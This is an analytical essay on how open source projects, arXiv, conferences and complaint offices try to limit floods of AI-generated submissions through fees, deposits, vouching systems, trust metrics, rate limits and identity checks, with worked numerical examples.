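The conference received 6,342 full submissions and accepted 858, according to *IJCAI 2026* (GI, 2026), a report by the German Informatics Society. The program chair, Diego Calvanese, said the policy had limited submissions, which helped the organizers maintain the quality of review. But MyHuiban (2025), a site that tracks conferences, lists 5,651 submissions for 2024 and 5,404 for 2025, so the 2026 total is about 17% higher than the year before. The counts may cover different tracks, and joining with the European conference probably attracted more papers.

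Without the fee, the number might have risen further. Submissions to NeurIPS, another large AI conference, grew by 38% between 2024 and 2025, based on figures in *Position* (Zhong, 2026). But IJCAI submissions fell slightly that year with no fee, so NeurIPS is a poor guide to what would have happened in Bremen. A better test would compare how many papers the same authors submitted before and after the fee, and check whether the papers they dropped were their weaker ones.

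A $100 fee is trivial for a well-funded laboratory compared with the cost of sending someone to Bremen, and a fee high enough to deter the laboratory would exclude researchers with little funding. A deposit eases this problem because it can be expensive for people who send junk and nearly free for everyone else, provided they can spare the money until it is refunded.

### Paying to give work away

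Deposits on pull requests and vulnerability reports are still mostly proposals. Curl's lead developer resisted the idea, and programmers who like it disagree about where the money should go. In one online debate, some wanted to destroy forfeited deposits so that maintainers couldn't profit from rejecting people, while others preferred a nonrefundable dollar to a charity of the contributor's choice. Refunds need a payment system that works in most countries and charges no more than the deposit. Cryptocurrency could automate refunds, but a first-time user may have to prove their identity to an exchange and wait days before sending a deposit.

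Several developers in the same debate objected to paying anything. They said they had already given their time by fixing the bug, and would rather keep the fix in a private copy than pay to share it. Another called a dollar a bargain for getting ahead of a mass of AI-written requests. A comment thread can't show how common either reaction is, but these comments suggest that a fee could change who contributes as well as how many people do. Someone who fixes a bug out of generosity gains nothing personally by paying the dollar, while someone building a résumé does, and may already be spending hundreds of dollars on AI tools. A fee would then drive away people who contribute out of generosity and keep those who want to advance their careers, much as Fourie's journal fee keeps the author who badly needs a publication.

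Money could also change how maintainers and contributors treat each other. A contributor who has paid may expect an answer by a deadline that the volunteer maintainer never agreed to. A maintainer who receives $20 for a review may do it more willingly, or may start to see it as badly paid work. Fourie points out that we can't tell from a list of journals' fees whether paying referees gets more reviewing done. The paid badges and boosts on freelance sites are also weak evidence, because everyone on those sites was already working for money.

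### Waivers, smaller deposits and credits

Waivers are the usual way to avoid excluding people who can't afford a fee. In Fourie's survey, 88 journals offered one to authors in low-income countries and 18 had a student rate. In the tribunals, where people have to apply and prove that they are poor, the application is another ordeal, and many who can't afford the fee never get the waiver. Basing waivers on the sender's country avoids the paperwork, but it misses poor people in rich countries and encourages others to lie about where they live.

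A recipient could also scale the deposit to income. Someone with a tenth of the usual income might post $2 where others post $20. Insincere senders would then claim to be poor and risk only the smallest deposit on offer. Even $2 may be enough to deter them, because a sender who forfeits it 90% of the time loses $1.80 on average, well above the 40 cents that the agent's owner hoped to gain. Small deposits for everyone would therefore stop most bulk senders without income checks, though they wouldn't stop anyone with a serious plan to plant malicious code.

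Fees can instead rise with the amount at stake. English county courts charged £50 for an online claim of up to £300 and more for larger ones, which burdened small claims less than the tribunals' flat rates did. But many complaints and nearly all patches involve no sum of money on which to base a fee, and a complaint office would still be charging people for something they have a right to.

Recipients could also ask for credits instead of money. Zhong proposes a system in which researchers earn credits by reviewing. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Researchers could spend five points to skip a reviewing duty, 50 to get an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper, or 100 on free conference registration. Submitting a paper could also require credits. If each paper needs three reviews, an author who has written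 three reviews has done as much reviewing as the paper will need. A fee can't guarantee that, because money doesn't create more qualified reviewers. An open source project could similarly give priority to people who had tested other contributors' patches.

AI makes such credits easier to earn dishonestly. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML flagged about 1% of its reviews as AI-written despite a rule against it. Zhong expects such detection to catch fewer people as they learn how it works. If a careless AI-written review earned credit, people could use one piece of generated text to earn the credit needed to submit another. Someone would have to check the reviews before awarding credits, which would take some of the time the credits were meant to save.

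Credits also don't help newcomers. A beginner with one useful patch has no credits, and may not know the project well enough to earn any by reviewing. The project could give each newcomer a few free credits, but someone with a hundred accounts would collect them a hundred times.

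## Vouching systems in use

A newcomer with no credits can sometimes rely on another person's reputation. If a trusted member vouches for the newcomer, the project's maintainers have a reason to read the newcomer's work, and the member has a reason to be careful about whom to recommend. Open source projects already use vouching, and so does arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review.

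### How Vouch admits a stranger

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, leads Ghostty, an open source terminal program. In SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, he says that before AI he might get one bad pull request every six months, but then it began to feel like one every other week, about 13 times as many. Hashimoto had released a tool to keep such requests out by February 7, 2026, when Willison (2026) linked to it in *Vouch*. Posting as mitchellh, he credited the idea to Pi, a project that already ran a similar system.

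A project that uses Vouch keeps a plain text file called VOUCHED.td in its repository, with one username per line, according to the documentation (mitchellh's *Vouch*). A minus sign before a username means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow. When somebody opens a pull request, an automatic check looks up whether they are vouched, denounced or unknown. Bots and people who can already change the code skip the check. The project can set the software to close pull requests from everyone who isn't vouched, or only from people it has denounced.

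An authorized person vouches by writing "vouch" in a comment, and the software edits the file. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people with write access to the project could vouch at launch, so being vouched for didn't allow a contributor to vouch for others. Under a slightly later version of the documentation, mitchellh's *Vouch* (2026), people who only sort incoming issues can also vouch, and a project can name additional vouchers in a separate file.

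Each project sets its own standard for admission. Hashimoto's is low: he expects people only to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute. Ghostty asks first-time contributors to open a discussion and briefly explain, in their own words and without AI, what they want to change and why. Once a maintainer replies "!vouch", the contributor can send pull requests. Until then, the software closes any they open.

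In practice, a contributor seeking a vouch submits a short application before any code. If a maintainer needs two minutes to read an application and 20 to review a pull request, fifty applications take under two hours, while fifty pull requests take almost 17. The application saves time even if the maintainer learns nothing about the sender, because the maintainer can also turn down an unwanted change before anyone writes it.

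AI can also write a contributor's introduction, regardless of the instructions. A contributor has to pass only once to send any number of pull requests, whereas freelancers write a new proposal for every job. Once contributors are accepted, the system relies on the threat of denunciation to keep them careful. This threat is still stronger than curl's bans were, because anyone who opens a new account starts out unknown and has to introduce themselves again.

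There is little evidence of how projects using Vouch have fared. Later in February, mitchellh wrote that more projects were adopting it successfully and that he was hearing of positive results, but he gave no figures. Vouch's GitHub page had 3,024 stars within eleven days of its creation, but stars are GitHub's version of bookmarks and measure interest rather than results. A useful test would count how many newcomers asked for a vouch, how many sent something worth merging, and how many gave up when the software closed their first pull request.

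Ghostty has become harder to study. In April, Hashimoto (2026) announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* that the project would move elsewhere because outages were interrupting its work almost every day. Vouch's text file can move with it, but the file identifies trusted people by their GitHub usernames. The same username might belong to somebody else on another site, so the project would have to match the accounts or ask people to introduce themselves again.

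### When a vouch is worth believing

A voucher may know things that a submission can't show, such as whether the newcomer finishes what they start and can explain their own code. The voucher must also have a reason to be honest about it. Let g be what the voucher gains by helping the newcomer, L what the voucher loses if the newcomer causes trouble, and r the chance that this happens and somebody traces it back to the voucher. Vouching pays when g is greater than rL. A voucher will therefore recommend sincere newcomers and refuse insincere ones when

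r (sincere) × L < g < r (insincere) × L.

Suppose the voucher gains 5 from doing a favor, and that sincere newcomers cause trouble 2% of the time and insincere ones 50%. The voucher will recommend only sincere newcomers if L, the voucher's loss when a recommended newcomer causes trouble, is between 10 and 250. The voucher recommends everyone if L is below 10 and nobody if it is above 250. If an insincere newcomer offers a bribe worth 20, the gain from vouching for that person rises to 25, and L has to be over 50 to deter the voucher from accepting.

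If L is zero, a vouch is as uninformative as the freelance site's free availability flag. Raising L doesn't help if the voucher can't tell the two kinds of newcomer apart, because r then looks the same for both. A vouch from someone who has never met or worked with the newcomer therefore adds very little information, however much they stake on it.

Ghostty's maintainers have a strong reason to vouch carefully, since they will have to review whatever comes in, but they often know nothing about the applicant beyond the application. An ordinary contributor who has worked with the applicant elsewhere would know more, but can't vouch unless the project gives them that power. The list also doesn't have to record who vouched, so a project that wanted to hold those people responsible would have to search old comments. Responsibility is easier to trace in the Linux kernel's sign-off system, which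 GitHub counts among Vouch's forerunners, because each person who passes a patch along adds their name to it.

### arXiv's endorsers

arXiv has long required an endorsement from an established author before somebody's first paper in a field, but until this year most academics could ignore the rule, because an email address at a reputable institution was enough. In *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*, Jones (2026) reports that the address stopped being enough on January 21. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs an arXiv council, explained the change as an attempt to clamp down on a rising tide of fraudulent submissions. One automatic route remains in mathematics, according to the rules in *Math Endorsement*. The author needs both an institutional address and a share in a paper that a co-author has already posted. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor can qualify, while a student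 posting alone for the first time has to find an endorser.

arXiv advises authors to ask someone who knows them personally and knows the subject. A supervisor is a good voucher, with months of private knowledge and a name in the field to protect. Someone who gets a request from a stranger has neither the knowledge nor much at stake. arXiv doesn't tell its users who endorsed whom, so a bad endorsement brings no public embarrassment. It can take away a careless endorser's right to endorse, but few professors would miss the requests.

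Endorsers also gain almost nothing from endorsing a stranger, so many will probably refuse strangers instead of approving them unchecked. At least one astronomer refuses every request for lack of time. Monperrus, another endorser, asks for the full draft and runs it through an AI review, arguing that nobody can endorse a researcher "in a vacuum". That is a reasonable way to treat a stranger, but the endorser is then judging the text, which arXiv's moderators could do themselves.

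Submissions kept rising after January, and in October arXiv added a monthly cap. They might have risen more without the January rule. But Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes a sharp increase in papers per author, which endorsement can't limit because each author needs it only once per field. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that papers by established authors with clean records usually pass unless something raises a concern, and that new authors get a closer look. That approach made sense when established authors wrote a few papers a year and worried about being wrong in front of colleagues.

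### Advogato's limit on fake accounts

Vouch lets one project read another's list, so that a person whom the first project trusts can enter the second without a new vouch. Hashimoto hopes that projects with shared values will form a "web of trust" this way. The risk is that an attacker then needs to fool only one of them. If each of 20 projects would turn an attacker away 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one lets the attacker in is

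1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Programmers worked on this problem long before AI coding tools. Levien and Aiken designed a rule for deciding whom to accept, given a map of who vouches for whom (*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, 1998). Levien later ran a version of it on Advogato, a website for free software developers, and discusses that experience in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004). Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master (C2 Wiki, *Advogato Trust Metric*), and all trust began with four people whose names were written into the software.

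Trust on Advogato works like a limited supply of tokens. Each member can receive only so many, and the limit is lower for members further from the founders. A member uses one token to be accepted and can pass the rest to people they have certified. The software uses a standard calculation called maximum flow to find the distribution that uses the most tokens, then accepts everyone who uses one.

Fake accounts can get tokens only through a real member who has certified one of them by mistake. If that member's capacity is c, at most c − 1 tokens can get through. So

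fake accounts accepted ≤ the sum of (c − 1) over all the members who were fooled.

The number of fake accounts doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so creating more of them gains the attacker nothing.

For example, a site might have one founder, with a capacity of 10. The founder certifies Ana, Omar and Chi, who each have a capacity of 3, and anyone they certify has a capacity of 1. Ana certifies Dev and Eli, and Omar certifies Fay. Chi mistakenly certifies a fake account, whose owner uses it to certify 1,000 more fakes. Chi can pass on two tokens, but the first fake has a capacity of 1, so it can take only one token, which it uses itself, leaving none for the other fakes. The site accepts the seven real people and one fake.

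| Who is fooled | Fakes accepted if one vouch from any accepted account is enough | Fakes accepted by Advogato's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chi certifies one fake, which certifies 1,000 more | 1,001 | 1 |
| Chi certifies ten fakes, which certify 1,000 more | 1,010 | 2 |
| Chi and Omar each certify ten fakes, which certify 1,000 more | 1,020 | Up to 4 |
| The founder certifies ten fakes, which certify 1,000 more | 1,010 | Up to 9 |

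The fakes can also crowd out real people. In the third row, Omar has only two tokens to pass on, and if he gives both to fakes, Fay doesn't get in. The last row shows how much the result depends on the people at the center.

A blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, disputes Levien's result. A member's capacity depends on who certifies them, so an attacker who controls what fooled members do might use some of them to raise the capacity of others. The number of fakes accepted could then grow with the square of the attacker's effort. A commenter replied that Levien's proof still holds if the worst fooled members can do is certify bad accounts. Which assumption is right depends on whether the attacker has tricked members or taken over their accounts.

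Shared Vouch lists have no such limit built in. In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes an index that collects every public VOUCHED.td file and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. The next step would be to approve contributors automatically. But any account can star a project, so someone with a thousand fake accounts could create a project, star it from each account and have it vouch for all of them. Counting tokens from a few known projects would be safer than counting stars.

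### A contributor who earned trust for years

Advogato's rule limits how many bad accounts get in, but even one can do serious harm. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, and found a backdoor hidden in it. An account named Jia Tan had been sending xz useful patches since 2021. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that the project was moving slowly and pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released the versions with the backdoor.

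Anyone who vouched for the xz contributor Jia Tan in 2023 would have done so honestly, based on well over a year of good work. A reputation keeps people honest only while it is worth more to them than what they could gain by betraying it. Most contributors valued a good reputation at xz for its own sake, but Jia Tan wanted one as a means of getting into other people's computers.

Hashimoto doesn't claim in the documentation that Vouch protects against a manipulator who talks their way onto the list. As It's FOSS explains, that person still can't merge anything, because a reviewer has to do that. A vouch should therefore only get a newcomer's contributions read. Jia Tan did the most damage after gaining the power to publish releases, and a project that grants that power because someone has been around for a while has the same weakness whether or not it uses Vouch.

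The xz operation took more than two years, but agents can build a modest record much faster. Godot (2026), the game engine project that turned down de Icaza's fix, treats contributors as new until they have four merged pull requests. If a project merges 40% of strangers' pull requests, as in Afroz and colleagues' sample, an agent whose patches are about as good as other strangers' needs ten attempts on average to get four merged. At $1 of computing per attempt, that would cost $10 for one account and $1,000 for a hundred. At 20 minutes per review, maintainers would spend over three hours on each account.

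The project would get some working fixes, and an agent's owner who only wanted a good-looking profile might never do any harm. But the account's record wouldn't be evidence that anyone behind it knows the code. Godot's restrictions on AI don't change this much if the owner doesn't disclose the agent.

### Shared lists of people to refuse

Projects can share denunciations as well as vouches. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. These came from 1,074 accounts, and Raskin and colleagues found that the typical account had sent just one. If every project had refused an account as soon as any of them flagged it, they would have stopped at most 712 of the pull requests, or 40%. The real figure would be lower, because some people had probably sent several before anybody flagged the first, and others would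 have opened new accounts.

Sharing a list also multiplies the effect of mistakes. Suppose a contributor is active in 20 projects, each of which has a 0.5% chance of denouncing them wrongly. If the projects keep separate lists, a mistake shuts the contributor out of only the project that made it. If all 20 honor one another's lists, a single mistake shuts the contributor out of every project, and the chance of that happening is 9.5%.

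A one-word comment is enough to denounce someone in Vouch, and giving a reason is optional. The documentation's example of a reason is "Submitted AI slop", which is hard for the accused to disprove. Each project sets its own policy, including on appeals. A contributor whose pull request is closed automatically at one project may have to work out that the denunciation came from another, then persuade a maintainer there who has already decided not to spend more time on them. The file of denunciations is normally public, so employers can read it too.

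Sharing vouches seems safer for contributors than sharing denunciations, because someone missing from a list of vouched contributors can still introduce themselves. As a middle course, a project could treat another project's denunciation as a reason to look more closely, and drop it after a year unless someone renews it.

### Newcomers without contacts

Before arXiv, physicists learned of new results through personal contacts. Sigurðsson recalls that in the 1980s the big institutes mailed their preprints to friends at other institutes, and that Harvard would send a single copy to Princeton or Berkeley but nothing to many other universities. As a graduate student, he waited in the hallway for a professor to finish with the week's papers and throw them out. arXiv let anyone read preprints, but its endorsement system makes personal contacts matter somewhat again for those who want to post. Someone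 working alone has to email strangers for an endorsement that a student at a large laboratory can get from a colleague.

One independent researcher described the result in an *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv's support staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only the researcher's side, but it sensibly proposes that arXiv accept a paper provisionally and have its own reviewers decide whether to post it. This would give people without contacts another way in, but it would use staff time that endorsement was meant to save.

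When nobody can vouch for a newcomer, maintainers often judge the account instead. This may partly explain why merge rates for one-time contributors have fallen. GitHub plans to let projects automatically exempt people from its limits if they have had a pull request merged in the same project, have an account of a certain age, or belong to an organization.

Of these, the earlier merged pull request is the most informative, since a maintainer once examined that person's work. Account age is very weak evidence because anyone can open a hundred accounts today for free and leave them unused for a year. Someone who joins GitHub this afternoon to report a crash can't make their account any older, so the requirement burdens sincere senders more than insincere ones. Membership in an organization is useful if it means the project's own organization, but anyone can create a new one for free.

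A project can instead give every stranger one chance. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang recommends reading each outside contributor once, then expecting "some more costly signal" before giving them more attention. Under that rule, maintainers would still have had to read 1,074 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests described above. Beginners get a fair hearing if their first patch is good, but no second chance if it is clumsy. ezyang acknowledges this: "I'm pulling up the ladder… but you also have stilts now". The stilts are AI agents that can answer a beginner's questions about unfamiliar code.

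Asking newcomers to introduce themselves before they submit code is kinder than requiring an existing contact. They only have to write a few sentences, and they find out whether the project wants the change before spending a weekend on it. Excalidraw accepted Ruiz's arrowheads after a discussion of this kind. People who are shy or write poor English may find the introduction harder than the patch, and Ghostty's ban on AI in the request takes away the tool that would help them most. A project could allow translation and still ask applicants to decide for themselves what to say.

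Small first tasks let newcomers build a record that maintainers have seen for themselves. Godot wants newcomers to start with bug fixes and documentation, and to ask permission before adding features or reorganizing code. The project says it aims to put up barriers without cutting off the supply of future maintainers. But agents finish small, well-described tasks most easily, as matplotlib's maintainers found. A task is a better test if a maintainer discusses it with the contributor afterward.

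Mentoring gives a project the private knowledge that makes a vouch believable. Ghostty's AI policy bans people who send bad AI-written work, but Hashimoto also offers there to help junior developers who put the AI aside and make a real effort. GitHub points to mentoring in the Python community and contributor training at Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. After a few weeks of working with a newcomer, a mentor knows whether they understand the code and can tell other projects.

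The difficulty with mentoring is the time it takes. Three hours a week for twelve weeks is 36 hours, enough for a mentor to review 108 pull requests at 20 minutes each. At $60 an hour, that time costs $2,160. Someone other than the volunteer would have to pay for it, such as a foundation or a company that depends on the software. Google Summer of Code has paid newcomers to work with open source mentors since 2005, but it pays the newcomers far more than the mentors. Even with generous sponsors, mentoring can reach only a small fraction of the people who submit something to a project.

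England's Housing Ombudsman used a form of vouching that tenants could bypass by waiting. Until October 2022, social housing tenants who had finished their landlord's complaints process needed a referral from a "designated person", such as a member of Parliament, a local councillor or a tenant panel, to go to the Ombudsman immediately. Those without a referral could apply directly after eight weeks. Parliament abolished both the referral requirement and the wait in the Building Safety Act 2022.

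## Rate limits in use

A rate limit lets strangers submit without a sponsor, a payment or a puzzle, but only a limited number of times. It can still work as a signal, as Greenhouse's "dream job" flags do, because a sender who uses one slot has one fewer for everything else.

### Two signals for a whole job market

The American Economic Association has used this idea since 2006 in the job market for new economists. A candidate may apply to a hundred or more departments, and each department can interview only a small fraction of its applicants. Many departments hesitate to interview a strong candidate who would probably go elsewhere, and candidates claim to be keen in every cover letter. So the association lets each candidate send a signal of special interest to at most two departments before the interviews.

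A signal is free to send, but a department that gets one knows that the candidate passed over nearly every other employer to send it. Departments learn very little from not getting one, because every candidate has to leave out almost all of them. In 2010 the association's committee on the job market reported survey evidence that the signals had helped candidates and departments find each other.

The same reasoning puts a price on a slot under any limit. If a sender has more submissions than slots and uses the slots on the best ones,

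cost of using a slot = value to the sender of the best submission left out.

Suppose somebody has ten patches, worth from $10 down to $1 to them in $1 steps, but can submit only two. Each one they send takes a slot that could have gone to the $8 patch. Somebody with a single bug report gives up nothing by sending it. A limit therefore burdens only prolific senders, and rich ones can't buy more slots. But it only makes each sender choose among their own submissions, so an agent owner's best patch out of fifty may still be worse than a newcomer's only one.

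A limit can also make it worthwhile to check work before sending it. Suppose an agent's owner has 50 draft patches, five of them good, and gains $20 from each one that a project merges. Without a limit, the owner sends all 50 unchecked and makes $100. With a limit of two, sending unchecked drafts brings in $4 on average. If testing a draft costs $1, finding two good ones takes about 17 tests, so the owner spends $17 to make $40. The maintainer then receives two good patches instead of 50 mostly bad ones.

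But if only one of the 50 drafts is good, finding it costs about $25 on average, more than it is worth, so the owner sends two drafts at random. The maintainer's queue gets shorter, but the share of good patches in it doesn't improve.

In both cases the owner has only two slots in total. The limits now in use differ a good deal on that point:

| Limit | Size | What it covers | When a slot becomes free |
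|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' signals | 2 | The whole job market | The next hiring season |
| GitHub's pull request limit | Set by each project | One project | As soon as a request is closed or merged |
| arXiv's cap | 2 new papers | All of arXiv | The next calendar month |

### GitHub's limits, February to October

GitHub began with blunter tools that shut out all outsiders. In February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two settings. One turns off pull requests and hides the existing ones. The other accepts pull requests only from collaborators, the people a project has already let in.

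The limit on open pull requests followed on June 17, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). A project sets how many requests anyone without write access can have open at once. Requests opened by an AI agent count toward its user's limit. Maintainers can exempt individual people they trust. Drafts don't count, so contributors can still ask for feedback on unfinished work, but an agent can also open many drafts. GitHub justifies the limit much as an economist would, arguing that contributors with few slots have to decide which of their changes most deserve review before a maintainer sees any of them.

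In August, GitHub let organizations manage the limit for all their projects in one place (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*). This saves administrators work, but the limit apparently still applies to each project separately. If an organization with 40 projects set the limit at two, one person could still have 80 pull requests open.

On October 28 GitHub added two of the automatic exemptions it had been planning. A project can now let people exceed the limit once their account reaches a certain age, or once the project has merged a certain number of their pull requests. Meeting either condition is enough, so a project that turns on the age rule also exempts old accounts that have never contributed anything.

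GitHub has gone further with issues, which projects have been able to limit to collaborators since June 29. Chiang finds this more worrying than the pull request limits, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report a problem. A cap on issues would be less restrictive, and GitHub said in June that it was developing one.

### Relief for maintainers, but few numbers

The maintainers quoted in GitHub's announcement are pleased with the limit. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says it has helped the team want to review pull requests again, because knowing that a contributor hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones "makes it much easier to want to look". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says enthusiastic users were sending batches of nearly identical requests even before AI sped up the process. The limit lets Homebrew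 keep accepting outside contributions at a pace its maintainers can manage.

Tindle describes a small recovery of good faith, and it is encouraging that a limit could produce one. But GitHub picked these comments for its announcement, and Tindle is only hoping that the limit will help with the backlog.

Lamb (2026) is gloomier in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*. Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program for running database queries. The project introduced limits after some contributors opened ten or more pull requests in a day. In October Lamb still felt overwhelmed, with many requests coming from new contributors, and often took weeks to respond to established ones. The limits may have been too recent to help much, and they can't do much about a growing number of people who each send one or two requests.

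Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, past contributors, requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old. Lamb believes most contributors mean well and admits that these priorities make it harder for newcomers to build a record. So even with limits on how much each person sends, a maintainer may prioritize requests based on who sent them.

GitHub's announcements give no figures on how many projects use the limits or how their queues changed. The monthly count of pull requests flagged as slop stopped rising around the time of the release, but the researchers didn't record which projects had a limit. A good test would compare similar projects with and without a limit, and count how many sincere contributors reached it.

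Such a test might expose a weakness in GitHub's design. A slot comes back as soon as a request closes, so the limit controls how many requests a person has open at once, not how many they send in a month. If each rejection takes six and a half hours, about the median in Raskin and colleagues' data, a sender with one slot can get three requests rejected in a day and open a fourth. The eleven requests that maintainers merged took a median of 3.3 days. That sample is too small to rely on, but careful review takes longer than a quick rejection, so a sincere contributor's slot may well stay occupied longer than a careless sender's. A project could fix this by counting each rejected request against the sender's limit for a month.

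### arXiv's two papers a month

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast somebody could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt individually with people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit hard to identify. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it works out what counts as normal and improves its tools.

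arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. It took eight years to double, and then only two more to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers.

In October, the first month of the cap, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September. The cap didn't reverse the growth, but it may have slowed it. Submissions rose roughly 17% from September to October 2024, from 20,569 to about 24,000, and a similar rise this year would have produced about 47,000. But a single earlier autumn is a weak basis for a forecast, since the 2024 increase may have been unusual.

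A cap of two also affects only people who would have sent three or more. If 1,000 people had each planned to send five papers, the cap would have cut October's total by 3,000 papers, or about 7% of September's volume. Growth in submissions from everyone else could easily offset a drop of that size. Some of the missing papers would also be posted in November, since anyone who writes fewer than 25 papers a year can eventually post them all.

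Teams can get around the cap more easily because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Members of a large collaboration can therefore take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Five colleagues can post ten papers a month with all five names on every one.

The total doesn't show which papers people held back. If prolific authors dropped their thinnest papers, or combined three thin ones into one decent one, moderators would be better off even in a record month. If they submitted whatever they finished first, the cap would only have delayed the rest. arXiv could find out by comparing what the same people submitted before and after October 1, including papers submitted by a co-author.

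Combining work is less welcome in software. A contributor who has five small fixes but is allowed only one pull request has a reason to combine them, and reviewers generally find one large, mixed change harder to check than five small ones.

### Who sends the slop

Rate limits work best when a few people send most of the bad submissions. But in Raskin and colleagues' data, the typical account behind the 1,786 pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop sent just one of them. A lifetime limit of one such request per account across all GitHub projects would be far harsher than any limit in use, yet it would have stopped at most 40% of them, the same maximum as a shared list of denunciations.

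GitHub's actual limits apply to one project at a time, which weakens them further. The flagged requests came from an average of 15.88 accounts per project, or about 1,207 account-project pairs across 76 projects. A lifetime limit of one request per account per project would have let about 1,207 requests through and stopped about 579, or 32%. At click, 256 accounts sent the 291 flagged requests, so the same limit would have stopped only 35.

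A rate limit can't keep out the typical sender of slop without also keeping out sincere newcomers, because both have sent only one submission.

The sample may make senders look less prolific than they are. An account with one flagged request may have sent thirty more to projects that closed them without comment. Ruiz noticed that some tldraw contributors had dozens of requests open on other projects, and one account in the slop data had 52 flagged requests. One person may also run several accounts. Since two projects dominate the sample, the pattern may differ elsewhere. DataFusion and Homebrew clearly had individuals who sent too much, and a limit makes sense there.

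GitHub's limits don't stop somebody who opens requests in hundreds of projects, because each limit applies to only one. GitHub acknowledges this and said in June that it was exploring controls that work across projects. With a limit of two requests per project, an agent's owner has 400 slots across 200 projects and little reason to choose carefully among patches. The economists' signals would become just as uninformative if candidates could send two to every department.

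### Counting people instead of accounts

Per-person limits also depend on telling people apart. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed why this is hard on an open network. A recipient sees only messages, and one person can send them under any number of names.

The recipient could try to catch this by requiring a puzzle solution for every name at the same moment, since one computer can solve only a limited number at once. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest participant, so someone whose computer is r times as powerful can pass as about r people. In the earlier example, Ormandy's free cloud machine computed hashes about 750 times as fast as one visitor's browser, so its user could pass as about 750 such visitors. If the puzzles don't have to be solved simultaneously, even someone with a slow computer can solve them one by one and acquire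 any number of names. Douceur also considered letting accepted participants vouch for new ones, and found that a group of attackers large enough to supply the required vouches can admit any number of fakes.

Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority can guarantee one identity per person. Without one, recipients count something other than people, such as internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese officials blocked some submissions to a public consultation by address. Such a block may shut out everyone in a library that shares one address, and an agent's owner can evade it by renting thousands of addresses.

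Governments are the obvious authority. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most exposed to flooding, so that software can enforce a limit per claimant. They add that identity systems can fill in details an agency already has, which makes claiming easier for people with valid claims. More than 100 jurisdictions have such systems, though some are much more developed than others.

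The drawback is that people have to identify themselves before anyone will listen. An agency could link a tenant's housing complaint to their tax dispute and their benefit claim, and a leak would expose all three. Some open source contributors use pseudonyms because an employer or a government might punish them for their work. The requirement also excludes people who lack official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at about 850 million. Even in rich countries, someone who has just lost their home may have lost their documents too, and may have an urgent reason to complain.

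In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and other researchers proposed personhood credentials to deal with the privacy problem. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and doesn't already have a credential from it, then issues one. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees the same pseudonym whenever that person returns, so it can count their submissions, but other websites see different pseudonyms, so the sites can't combine their records about that person.

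That protection also confines each limit to a single website. If GitHub accepted the credentials, it could count one person's pull requests across all the projects it hosts. Two ombudsmen with separate websites couldn't tell that the same person had sent a hundred complaints to each.

The issuer still has to identify people. If it asks for a passport, it excludes people who don't have one. If it scans irises, it holds data that people can't change after a leak. People can also rent out their credentials. If renting one costs $5, a hundred extra identities cost $500, which would deter somebody padding a résumé but not a serious attacker. Even when people use their own credentials, this doesn't show that they are sincere.

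### Long complaints and busy helpers

Limits on the number of submissions don't restrict their length. Schmitz and colleagues expect rate limits to help little when requests become longer or more complex, which happened in most of the flooding cases they collected. Suppose a caseworker needs half an hour for an ordinary complaint and two minutes for each page of a long one. A 200-page complaint then takes six hours and 40 minutes, about as long as 13 ordinary ones, but counts as only one submission. A page limit would address length more directly, as long as staff could accept more evidence when a case needed it.

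Some of the best contributors are among the people limits restrict most. De Icaza's team, for example, has dozens of improvements to Godot that it hasn't sent. If the project accepted AI-assisted work, allowed three open requests per person and took three weeks to review each one, 70 improvements from one team member would take 70 weeks. A maintainer who knew the team could exempt it, but somebody would first have to notice that it deserved an exemption.

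In complaint systems, people who send many complaints are often helping others. An advice charity might write to an ombudsman for 40 tenants in a month. A monthly limit of two complaints per account would turn away 38 of them, likely those least able to write for themselves. The office could count complaints by tenant instead, but that would also benefit claims companies that file in bulk for profit. The Netherlands dealt with the profit motive separately. After a surge of objections to official property valuations, it responded with a reform that stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests.

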